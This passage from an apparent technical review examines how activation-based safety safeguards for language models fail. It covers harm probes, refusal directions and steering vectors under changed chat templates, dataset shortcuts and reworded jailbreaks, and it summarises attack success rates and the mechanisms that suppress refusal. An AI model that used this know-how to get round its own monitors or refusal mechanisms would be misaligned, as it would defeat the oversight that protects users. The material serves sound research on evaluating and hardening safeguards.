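| The same, threshold moved | −2.5 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| Gap between means reduced to 0.8 | 0 | 0.71 | 66% | 34% |
| The same, threshold lowered | −1.6 | 0.71 | 98% | 88% |
| The same, threshold raised | 1.6 | 0.71 | 12% | 2% |

After the uniform shift, the probe misses more than two thirds of harmful requests, although its AUROC has not changed. Moving the threshold by the same 2.5 fully restores its original performance. An upward shift of 2.5 would be just as easy to correct, but the probe would flag 69% of harmless requests until the threshold was moved. When the gap shrinks, every threshold gives a poor result, because the tester can restore the original detection rate or the original false-alarm rate, but not both.

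For a linear probe, both failures have a simple geometric form. If the new template adds the same vector $d$ to every activation, then

$$s' = w^\top(x + d) + b = s + w^\top d,$$

and all scores move by the same amount. This is a pure calibration failure. The ranking gets worse if the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests turns away from the probe's weights. Suppose that the weights originally pointed along this direction and that the activations are equally spread out in every direction. A turn through an angle $\theta$ reduces the gap from $\Delta$ to $\Delta\cos\theta$. In the example, it takes a turn of about 78° to reduce the gap from 4 to 0.8. A turn of 35° leaves a gap of 3.3 and an AUROC of 0.99.

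Rotations of that smaller size occur when a model is updated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained harm probes on base models from four families and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The direction for harm had rotated by up to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC stayed similar. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. A team that upgrades its model might therefore keep the probe's weights, but it would still need to check the threshold on its own data.

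*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) measured both failures at once, although it changed the requests rather than the template. Five probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on requests like those used in training. The same probes, unchanged, scored between 0.701 and 0.860 on a harder set called Twin-70. Each probe's original threshold, which had caught about 95% of harmful requests, flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests in Twin-70.

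### How refusal depends on the tokens after the request

A model's own refusals depend on the template. When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow the instruction, three models from 2023 and 2024 refused harmful requests less often. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 Instruct 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 Instruct 7B. Mishra and colleagues found that these figures overstate how often the models began to comply, because Zhao and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an acceptance.

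Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, proposed an explanation for this dependence. The template tokens after the request are the same every time and come immediately before the reply, so during safety training a model may learn the shortcut of gathering information about the request at these tokens and using it to decide whether to refuse. They call this template-anchored safety alignment. They tested the idea on six models released in 2023 and 2024: two versions of Gemma 2, plus Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

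Their first experiment measured where the last template token directs its attention. An attention head, one of several units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer, distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it can read. Leong and colleagues added up the weight on the request and on the template tokens after it, and averaged each sum over the harmful requests and over the harmless ones. For a region $R$, the shift in attention is

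$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}},$$

where $\alpha_R$ is the average weight on that region. In Llama 3 8B, harmful requests reduced the attention on the request by 0.05 and increased the attention on the template by 0.045. One head that had attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request attended to the template's word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

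In Llama 2, attention on the request fell much further, by 0.178, but attention on the template rose by only 0.025. Almost all the remaining attention moved to the first token of the prompt, which comes before the request and so cannot contain information about it. Leong and colleagues suggest that heads attend to this token when no other token has useful information. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the attention results support the hypothesis much less clearly for Llama 2 than for Llama 3.

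Attention weights show which positions a head reads, but not whether what it reads changes the model's decision. Leong and colleagues therefore used activation patching. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information that attention heads took from one region with the corresponding information from the matched harmless request. They did this separately for the request and the template tokens, leaving out the last template token because they used it to measure the result.

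Leong and colleagues measured the outcome with a compliance score, which is how far the final layer's activation at the last template token lies along the direction from the mean for harmful requests to the mean for harmless ones. In cross-validation, the score separated harmful from harmless requests with an average accuracy of 98.7%. They expressed the effect of each intervention as a fraction of the original gap between the two requests' scores. For instance, if the harmful request scores −4 and the harmless one +6, an intervention that raises the harmful score to +2 closes 6 points of a 10-point gap, an effect of 0.6.

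Replacing the information from the template had a large effect after only a few important heads had changed, whereas replacing the information from the request had little effect. In most models, the effect of replacing the request information stayed much smaller even as Leong and colleagues included more heads. When they continued the intervention on the template while the models wrote their replies, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as, or more often than, under three established attacks. This included the two Llama 3 models, which had resisted some of those attacks.

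Leong and colleagues replaced the information at the template positions while leaving the template unchanged. This is good causal evidence that the information there affects the decision to refuse. It is weaker evidence that the decision depends on those particular tokens, because the researchers never swapped one template for another. The template tokens come after the request, so attention has already collected information about the request there. It might collect that information equally well at the tokens of another template.

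A case study by the same researchers gives some evidence for this. They gave Gemma 2 2B a harmful and a harmless prompt that ended in the same quotation mark. The activation at the quotation mark had a large effect in the middle layers, much like the activations at the template tokens. If ordinary punctuation can play this role, a generic template may preserve more of the refusal mechanism than the removal experiment suggests. But they compared only one pair of prompts on one small model.

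### Detaching the safeguard from the template

Leong and colleagues also fitted harm probes at each layer and template position of Llama 3 8B. Successful attacks reduced the share of activations classified as harmful at all these positions. Under failed attacks, the share near the end of the template started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of an ordinary harmful request. This suggests that a safeguard that checks only the template positions can miss successful attacks.

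Their remedy uses a direction found in the template but applies it throughout the reply. For a chosen layer $\ell$ and template position $\tau$, they took the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, $d_\tau^{(\ell)}$. At each position $i$ in the reply, the system then applies the rule

$$x_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, d_\tau^{(\ell)} & \text{if } x_i^{(\ell)} \cdot d_\tau^{(\ell)} > \lambda,\\[2pt] x_i^{(\ell)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

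The same vector serves first as a harm probe and then as a steering vector. If the reply begins to look harmful, the rule strengthens the signal that normally leads to refusal. Leong and colleagues chose the layer and position by testing how accurately each probe classified the first 50 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. They chose layer 13 for Llama 3 8B and layer 23 for Gemma 2 9B. They set $\lambda$ halfway between the average scores of the two kinds of reply.

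The remedy was tested against three types of attack: a fixed role-play prompt, suffixes generated by a model trained to write them, and prompts that another model rewrote repeatedly. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Type of attack | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Role-play | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
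| Gemma 2 9B | Repeated rewriting | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Role-play | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Repeated rewriting | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The reductions are large, and the probe's transfer from the template to the reply is also useful because a long reply offers many chances to detect harm. However, the harmful replies used to choose the probe and its threshold came from successful suffix and rewriting attacks, two of the three types in the test. The results for those two may therefore overstate how well the remedy would work against an unfamiliar attack. Leong and colleagues also reported no false-alarm rate for the remedy, so how often it would flag harmless conversations is unknown.

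Although the remedy is called "detaching", it also depends on the template. Its vector comes from a specific position in a specific template, and changing the prompt's format can still change the reply's activations. Leong and colleagues describe the remedy as a proof of concept that leaves the shortcut in the model's weights. They suggest that a lasting solution would probably require changes to safety training.

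### Steering vectors under changed prompts

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of a fixed intervention under changed prompts. They tested Llama 2 Chat 7B and Qwen 1.5 Chat 14B on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattery. They computed each steering vector from the activations at answers that did and did not show the behaviour. To change the prompts, they kept the user's questions the same but added instructions to show more or less of the behaviour, either in place of the default system prompt or before the user's message.

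To measure how well a vector works, they added it at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded how much the model favoured the target answer over the alternative. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is the vector's steerability, $s$. If $v_A$ is a vector fitted under prompt $A$ and $v_B$ one fitted under prompt $B$, its relative steerability on data $D_B$ in the new format is

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}.$$

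Relative steerability compares an unchanged safeguard with a refitted one. If the old vector has a slope of 1.5 under the new prompt and a refitted one has a slope of 2, relative steerability is 0.75, and refitting would recover the other quarter of the slope.

Vectors that worked well under the original prompt generally worked well under the changed ones. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.891 for Llama 2 and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation does not measure how much of the effect was lost, since it would still be 1 if every vector's effect halved. On average, steerability was lower under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen, and the vectors for several behaviours transferred poorly.

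Transfer also tended to be worse when the two prompts made the unsteered model behave differently, although the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama 2 and −0.46 for Qwen). An old vector is therefore less likely to work when a prompt has moved the model away from its usual behaviour, which is when an operator most needs steering as a safeguard.

Even when the prompt stayed the same, the answer format affected the results. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the target answer, yet for many behaviours the model was easier to steer when the target was A than when it was B, or the reverse. A vector can therefore depend on details of format even when its training examples are balanced. For several datasets, steering pushed the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. The experiments concern choices between fixed answers on two old models, and they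 did not test refusal or change the special tokens of the chat template.

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) found better transfer on a reasoning task. It computed steering vectors with one instruction template, then picked a reworded template at random for each test. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steering remained about as effective overall, though the best steering strength varied. An operator who keeps the strength fixed might lose more effectiveness.

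A steering vector's direction alone does not predict whether steering will work. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors fitted to the same data with seven types of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. The vectors from every prompt type still shifted the model's answers in the intended direction on average, and no type was consistently better than the others. If refitting produces a very different vector, a tester still has to measure the old one's effect.

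*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a small experiment on refusal. The paper studies distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger one, with and without the chat template. Adding the base model's refusal direction to students trained without the template reduced attack success in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, so the direction evidently still had some effect after training in a different format. However, the test used only 40 harmful prompts, and simply adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so the lower attack success rate does not show that the direction still worked as a safeguard.

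### Why separation can survive when a fitted safeguard fails

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, reported what looks like the opposite of template dependence. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 Chat 7B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3 mini, and put every question into a generic format developed for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. From 100 normal and 100 malicious questions, they drew 500 random pairs of two normal questions and 500 random pairs of one normal and one malicious question. At every layer, they used the activations at the last position of the prompt to compare the average cosine similarity of the two kinds of pairs.

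In the early layers, the average similarity between two normal questions was almost the same as between a normal and a malicious question. In the middle layers a gap opened, with the normal and malicious questions becoming less similar than the normal pairs. Li and colleagues then repeated the analysis with each model's default chat template. The similarities changed only slightly, and the gap opened and levelled off at largely the same layers. They concluded that their method works with any template, since an aligned model can decide whether to refuse from the content of the request alone.

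That last claim is hard to reconcile with the lower refusal rates that Zhao and colleagues measured without the closing template tokens. But Li and colleagues replaced one complete template with another, and the Alpaca format also ends with a label that marks the start of the response. A model may refuse more reliably with an unfamiliar label than with none.

Even if the separation is just as large under both templates, a fixed harm probe may not survive the change. Li and colleagues recalculated the similarities for each template and always compared activations produced in the same format. For any rotation $Q$ of the activation space,

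$$\cos(Qx, Qy) = \cos(x, y).$$

If a new template rotated all activations together, Li and colleagues' curves would not change. But a probe fitted under the old template would keep the same weights, which might now point in the wrong direction.

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. Under the original template, harmful requests centre on $(2, 0)$ and harmless ones on $(-2, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A probe that uses only the first number has an AUROC of 0.998. Under the new template, the centres are $(0.4, 1.96)$ and $(-0.4, -1.96)$. They are still 4 apart, but most of the difference is now in the second number, so the probe's AUROC falls to 0.71. Measuring only the distance between the centres would miss this drop. Refitting the probe restores the original AUROC.

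The similarity curves may also miss differences that a probe could use, because an average over random pairs can hide a difference that lies in only a few directions. Li and colleagues found no noticeable gap in the base versions of three of their models and concluded that safety training creates the ability to tell malicious questions apart. But Weng and colleagues, using a different measure on other models, could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts before instruction training.

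*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared raw text with chat-templated text in four instruction-tuned models, reading the last token in each case. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its harm directions caught an average of 69.3% of harmful requests in raw text and 90.8% with the template, where the average AUROC was 0.993. The paper chose the best layer separately for each format, so the comparison appears to measure how much information a refitted probe can recover. Format clearly matters even for refitted probes, but these results do not show how a probe fitted in one format performs in the other.

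*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. With safeguards learned from two different families of prompt templates, attacks succeeded 8.1% and 8.7% of the time. This suggests that the choice of template for fitting matters little, but the safeguard was again refitted for each family.

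### What a controlled test has yet to establish

There is little direct evidence on template changes, because none of these studies keeps a harm probe, a refusal vector or a rerouted model fixed and changes only the chat template. Tan and colleagues come closest for steering, but they tested other behaviours and changed the instructions rather than the template. Zhao and colleagues did change the template, but they measured the model's refusal rate.

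The evidence that a harm probe at the last template token is brittle is indirect. Experiments indicate that removing template tokens weakens refusal, and that scores at that position follow the model's decision to refuse. The scores should therefore fall when a template change weakens refusal, but no experiment has measured how far they would fall or whether a new threshold would correct for it.

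The inference is weaker for representation rerouting, which targets the activations that produce harmful replies. A different template could change those activations enough to weaken the protection. Lower refusal rates in ordinary models do not show that it would, because rerouting is meant to work even after the model has failed to refuse. Testing this would require running the same rerouted model with two templates and comparing attack success and false alarms.

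A probe at the last instruction token needs to be tested with a new system prompt or opening marker, but not with changes that come after the request, since those cannot affect its score. Latent Guard's results do not show the effect of a new system prompt or opening marker, because Mishra and colleagues kept the full chat template in all their tests.

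## Checking whether a probe has learned harm or wording

A harm probe can give the same scores under every template and still be measuring something other than harm. Developers train it on collections of harmful and harmless requests, which usually come from different sources. If one collection is mostly questions and the other mostly commands, the probe can separate them by sentence form alone. It will also do very well on held-out requests from the same two collections, because those differ in the same way.

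### How style can stand in for harm

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers. One reflects harm and averages 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The other reflects sentence form and averages 3 for questions and −3 for commands. Both have a standard deviation of 1. Every harmful request in the training data is a question, and every harmless one is a command. The difference between the harmful and harmless means is then $(2, 6)$, so a probe built from it gives form three times as much weight as harm. The table shows the results for weights of $(1, 3)$ and a threshold of 0.

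| Request | Average activation | Average score | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question (in training data) | (1, 3) | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Harmless command (in training data) | (−1, −3) | −10 | under 0.1% |
| Harmful command | (1, −3) | −8 | 0.6% |
| Harmless question | (−1, 3) | 8 | 99.4% |

On requests like those in training, the probe's AUROC is nearly 1, but it misses almost every harmful command. Lowering the threshold to −9 helps only a little, because the probe then catches 62% of harmful commands but also flags 38% of harmless ones. Its AUROC among commands is 0.67, whereas a probe that used only the harm number would reach 0.92. The activations contain the information about harm, but the probe could separate the two training collections with little use of it.

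### Testing on datasets the probe has not seen

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probe was a support vector machine, a standard classifier, which read the last layer's activations at the prompt's last token. They trained it on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and it classified a held-out fifth of the same data with over 98% accuracy.

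They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, together with one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested these probes on three datasets not used in training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share of harmful requests caught. Dolly contains only harmless requests, so every error on it is a false alarm. The table gives the results for the two Llama 3.1 models.

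| Model | Harmful training set | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | False alarms on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

All four probes had classified at least 99.4% of held-out requests correctly. The larger model did worse on both harmful datasets, and its probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged harmless Dolly instructions more often than harmful AdvBench requests.

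These figures come from a single threshold, and Wang and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the loss is a calibration failure. The flags do set limits on the answer. Let $t$ be the share of harmful requests flagged and $f$ the share of harmless ones. If the probe flags the harmful request in a pair but not the harmless one, the harmful request must have the higher score. This is true of $t(1-f)$ of all pairs. In another $f(1-t)$ the probe flags only the harmless request, so the order must be wrong. The remaining pairs could go either way, which gives

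$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \mathrm{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t).$$

For the 8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval, comparing AdvBench with Dolly gives an AUROC somewhere between 0.36 and 0.92. At 0.92, a new threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy, but at 0.36 the probe would rank requests worse than chance. Anyone repeating the test should therefore keep the raw scores and also calculate the exact AUROC.

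Sentence form may explain why the drop was so large. BeaverTails contains questions and answers, and ForbiddenQuestions contains questions. Alpaca consists of instructions, and most harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are also instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would therefore miss most of those requests, just as the probe in the invented example misses harmful commands. This explanation is an inference, because Wang and colleagues did not compare how often each dataset uses questions and commands. A tester could check it by reading a sample of each dataset, rewriting some of the missed commands as questions and running the probe again.

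Their results for probes that read the first layer also fit this explanation. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out data from the training sets. The model has barely begun to combine the words of the request at that depth, so the probes were probably relying on punctuation or individual words. They caught 23% to 33% of the requests in AdvBench, compared with 34% to 43% for probes at the last layer.

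### Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier

A simpler check is to train a classifier that has no access to the model. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which predicts whether a request is harmful from how often its words and short word sequences occur in the harmful and harmless training requests. Its accuracy on held-out data from the same datasets ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most combinations of datasets.

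This shows that the datasets are easy to tell apart by their words. The probe may not be using those words, since a probe that had learned to recognise harm would also do well on the same data. But a high score on these datasets is not evidence of anything beyond word recognition. A probe has to beat the word counts on some test to provide evidence that access to activations helps.

Wu and Wei (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that word counts alone could predict the labels in the public safety datasets they were able to check. On several datasets, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was close to its maximum AUROC after only 32 training examples. A tester can check a dataset for this problem by training a probe on a few dozen examples. If the probe is already almost perfect, the dataset is probably too easy to show whether the probe has learned harm or wording.

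### Removing the harm and keeping the form

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether probes respond to sentence form. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same. In their example, a request for instructions on making a bomb becomes "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful requests and a harmless dataset, then ran the probes on the altered requests.

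The cleaned requests are harmless, so the correct response is not to flag them, and low accuracy means many false alarms. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original data to 20.6% on cleaned AdvBench. In other words, the probe flagged 79.4% of the harmless requests. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the false-alarm rate was between 63% and 92%. (The caption to these results in the paper describes the accuracy on cleaned requests as high, which contradicts the figures.)

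They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests, which changed the phrasing but kept the harmless meaning. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench recovered to 96.0%. The table shows the false-alarm rates before and after paraphrasing for probes trained with Alpaca.

| Model | Cleaned AdvBench | After paraphrase | Cleaned HarmBench | After paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
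| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The drop in false alarms after paraphrasing is the paper's best evidence that phrasing affects the probes' decisions. The requests were harmless both before and after paraphrasing, so a change in harm cannot explain the drop. The choice of classifier made little difference. On the Gemma model, logistic regression and a small neural network had similar false-alarm rates on cleaned requests, although the neural network recovered slightly better after paraphrasing.

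Even so, the test changed more than the sentence form. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and some of the resulting sentences make little sense. The training data contained few such sentences, so the probe may have flagged some of them for their oddness. Paraphrasing could have removed that oddness along with the original phrasing.

The published results also leave out two useful comparisons. The first is the AUROC between the original harmful requests and their cleaned versions. If the originals still score higher, the probe has learned something about harm, and a stricter threshold would remove some of the false alarms. The second is the probe's detection rate on paraphrases of the original harmful requests. The experiment shows that a familiar form can cause false alarms, but without this rate we can't tell whether an unfamiliar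 form causes the probe to miss harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm but the probes don't use this understanding. When they asked three of the models directly whether each request was harmful, the answers were 96.5% to 100% correct. But they asked only about the original requests in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, not the cleaned ones, so it isn't clear that the models would have done better than the probes on the harder test.

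### Harmless requests with alarming words

The last check uses the safe half of XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless requests contain words that often appear in harmful ones, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these requests, and conclude that the probes also rely on trigger words. They don't give separate results for each model and training set.

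Other probes have passed the same check. The five probes in *The Entanglement Wall* each flagged at most 3 of the 250 harmless XSTest requests, a false-alarm rate of 0% to 1.2%. Unlike Wang and colleagues' probes, they used a difference of means instead of a support vector machine, read layers before the last, and took the highest value of each activation component across the whole request. Their harmful training data and the separate sample used to set each threshold both came from AdvBench.

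No experiment has established which of these differences matters. One possibility, again an inference, is that a probe trained on AdvBench's commands gives XSTest's questions low scores whatever words they contain, because questions look so unlike commands. A good result on XSTest could then come from the same kind of shortcut that causes failures elsewhere.

### High scores on data from the same source

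Newer work still reports high scores. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained neural-network probes on final-layer activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They measured performance with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and recall $R$ is the share of harmful requests flagged. The F1 score was 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0.

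These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues', because Khatri and colleagues tested each probe only on data from the dataset it was trained on. They split WildJailbreak at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, and used the other two datasets' own training and test splits. The experiments therefore correspond to Wang and colleagues' first test, in which accuracy was also very high.

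The WildJailbreak score could reflect a difference in vocabulary between the harmful and harmless requests, as Khatri and colleagues did not compare the probe with a word-count classifier. They also used only the plainly worded requests, about 100,000 of them, and left out those written to get past a model's defences. BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0 were harder, although low scores there could also come from disputed labels.

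They conclude that models already hold safety information in "linearly separable form". Their experiment does not establish this, because the probe was a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, which can separate data that a linear boundary cannot. They also did not test whether harm is what separates the two classes.

### Separable activations and causal claims

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that a probe's accuracy can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes greatly. They compared three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, one fine-tuned to give stock refusals, and one fine-tuned to explain why a request is harmful. They trained linear probes for each version on the last prompt token of 300 AdvBench requests and 300 Alpaca instructions. Accuracy was about 99.7% at early, middle and final layers in all three.

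Llama Guard 3 classified the base model's responses as unsafe for 92.5% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 44.6% for the version trained on stock refusals and 35.6% for the version trained on explanations. The difference between the two sets of activations was present in all three models despite these different rates, so it does not by itself determine whether a model refuses.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that every harmful request came from AdvBench and every harmless one from Alpaca. Their probes could have separated the requests by source, topic or phrasing, so the researchers do not claim to have found a causal harm detector. Showing that a direction affects behaviour requires changing the model's activations along it and observing the result, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal.

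A monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies harm, even one that does not cause the model's behaviour, but it will fail where that correlation no longer holds. Steering needs stronger evidence, since adding a direction that separates two datasets may only change how the model responds to their style.

### Comparing requests on the same topic

Testing the probe on pairs of requests that differ as little as possible except in harm can remove many of these shortcuts. Wu and Wei built such pairs from 31 public collections of harmful requests. Claude rewrote each request as an ordinary person might type it, then wrote a harmless version that kept as many of the same words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about printing convincing banknotes and the harmless one is about stage money. The two requests in a pair differ by a median of seven words. When a word kept appearing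 only in harmful requests or only in harmless ones, later pairs used it in the other kind, so that no single word would predict the label.

Claude wrote both requests in each pair, so the probe cannot separate them by source. The task is also much harder to learn. Wu and Wei made similar pairs for five other tasks, and in all six a probe started close to chance and improved gradually as they added examples. The error (1 − AUROC) fell as models became larger, which suggests that larger models represent the relevant distinctions more clearly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, probes on larger models were no more reliable, possibly because the training data allowed a simpler solution. Wu and Wei trained and tested on pairs made by the same method, so their results do not show how well the probes would work on other data.

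*The Entanglement Wall* tested that kind of transfer with five probes trained on data from AdvBench and Alpaca. The probes lost much of their accuracy on Twin-70, the harder set. Each of its 70 pairs contains two requests on the same topic, such as analysing a malicious program for an authorised investigation and adapting it for an attack. A language model drafted the pairs, and the author reviewed each one by hand.

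Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. A threshold cannot make full use of this ranking, because scores also vary with topic. For example, a probe might give 80 to a harmful request about malware and 70 to the harmless one, but 50 to a harmful request about tax and 40 to the harmless one. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful tax request also flags the harmless malware request.

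A poorly placed threshold explains only part of the problem. With new thresholds chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Other types of classifier trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca data made a different trade-off at their original thresholds, flagging at most 21% of the harmless requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

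The same experiment gives some evidence that probes learn more than wording. Two text classifiers based on the frequencies of words and short strings of characters had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the ordinary test data, almost as high as the probes'. On Twin-70 they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely above chance. The probes also lost much of their accuracy, but they still separated harmful from harmless requests better than the text classifiers did.

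Careful pairing does not remove every surface cue. When trained on some of the Twin-70 pairs and tested on the rest, probes on three of the models reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995, but a word-count classifier reached 0.955. An automated reviewer judged that the two requests had the same general form in only 72% of the 450 pairs in the study. A tester therefore needs the word-count comparison even when the training and test data both consist of matched pairs.

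The best transfer came from two further methods with broader training data. They used about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, none taken from the test pairs, and allowed for the ordinary variation between activations. Their AUROC on Twin-70 was 0.943 to 0.974. With thresholds set on separate data from the same collection, they caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of harmless ones. On three further sets of pairs, they flagged fewer harmless requests (5% to 14%) but also caught fewer harmful ones (56% to 91%). These methods also used the chat template and combined the tokens differently, so the improvement may not come from the training data alone.

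## Testing a safeguard on reworded requests

A rewording test changes the wording of a request but not what the user wants, so a safeguard that responds to harm should classify both versions the same way. This is the opposite of a matched pair, which changes what the user wants and keeps most of the words. The tester also has to reword harmless requests in similar ways, because otherwise a safeguard could score well by flagging anything that looks unusual.

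### How wording can move the harm signal

The activation at the last instruction token contains information that attention has gathered from the whole prompt, including any role-play or justification around the request. Suppose this activation has two components and harm lies along $(1, 0)$. A plain harmful request gives $(4, 3)$, whose cosine similarity with the harm direction is 0.8. A rewording could halve the harm component, giving $(2, 3)$, or keep it and add other content, giving $(4, 6)$. Both changes lower the cosine to 0.55. Latent Guard uses cosines, so it could treat both changes the same way. A linear probe with weights $(1, 0)$ would score the first at 2 and the second at 4, which is also the plain request's score.

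Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how this cosine changes under jailbreaks, changes to a prompt that get a model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse to give. They used 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak on seven chat models from 2023 and 2024. Most types rarely worked on the three Llama models, so the main analysis covers Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B. To find the harm direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with the same structure and most of the same words, then took the difference of means at the last instruction token. This pairing removes many of the shortcuts that arise when the two classes come from different datasets.

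For plain harmful requests, the cosine between the activation and the harm direction rose sharply towards the end of the instruction, but in most of the models it was lower at that point for successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues also calculated the average change in the activation from the plain request to the jailbroken one. In both Vicuna models and in Qwen, this change pointed against the harm direction, so the jailbreaks reduced the harm component itself rather than only adding other content.

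MPT 7B was the exception, with a much smaller drop. The size of the drop did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Asking for the answer as a poem produced one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, while one type of role-play produced a smaller drop and succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen.

To test whether the loss of the harm signal contributes to a jailbreak's success, Ball and colleagues subtracted the average change for one type of jailbreak from the model's activations on other jailbreaks that had succeeded. They then repeated the experiment after removing the harm direction from the subtracted vector. The table gives the attack success rate after each intervention, averaged over types. Without intervention, the rate was 100%.

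| Model | Full vector | Harm direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

In the first three models, removing the harm direction from the vector made it much less effective, which is good evidence that these jailbreaks work partly by suppressing the harm signal. The vector still did better than a random one, so something else also contributes. In MPT 7B, removing the harm direction made little difference. Subtracting the full vector lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points in Qwen, which limits its use as a safeguard.

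A jailbreak can also affect the harm signal differently across layers. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the last token of harmful requests and their harmless rewrites, then applied them to seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. On plain requests, the probes for Llama 2 7B reached about 99% accuracy from the middle layers onwards. In roughly the first ten layers, they classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the last ten, they still classified jailbreaks from some methods as safe, but classified those from other methods as harmful even though these also obtained harmful answers.

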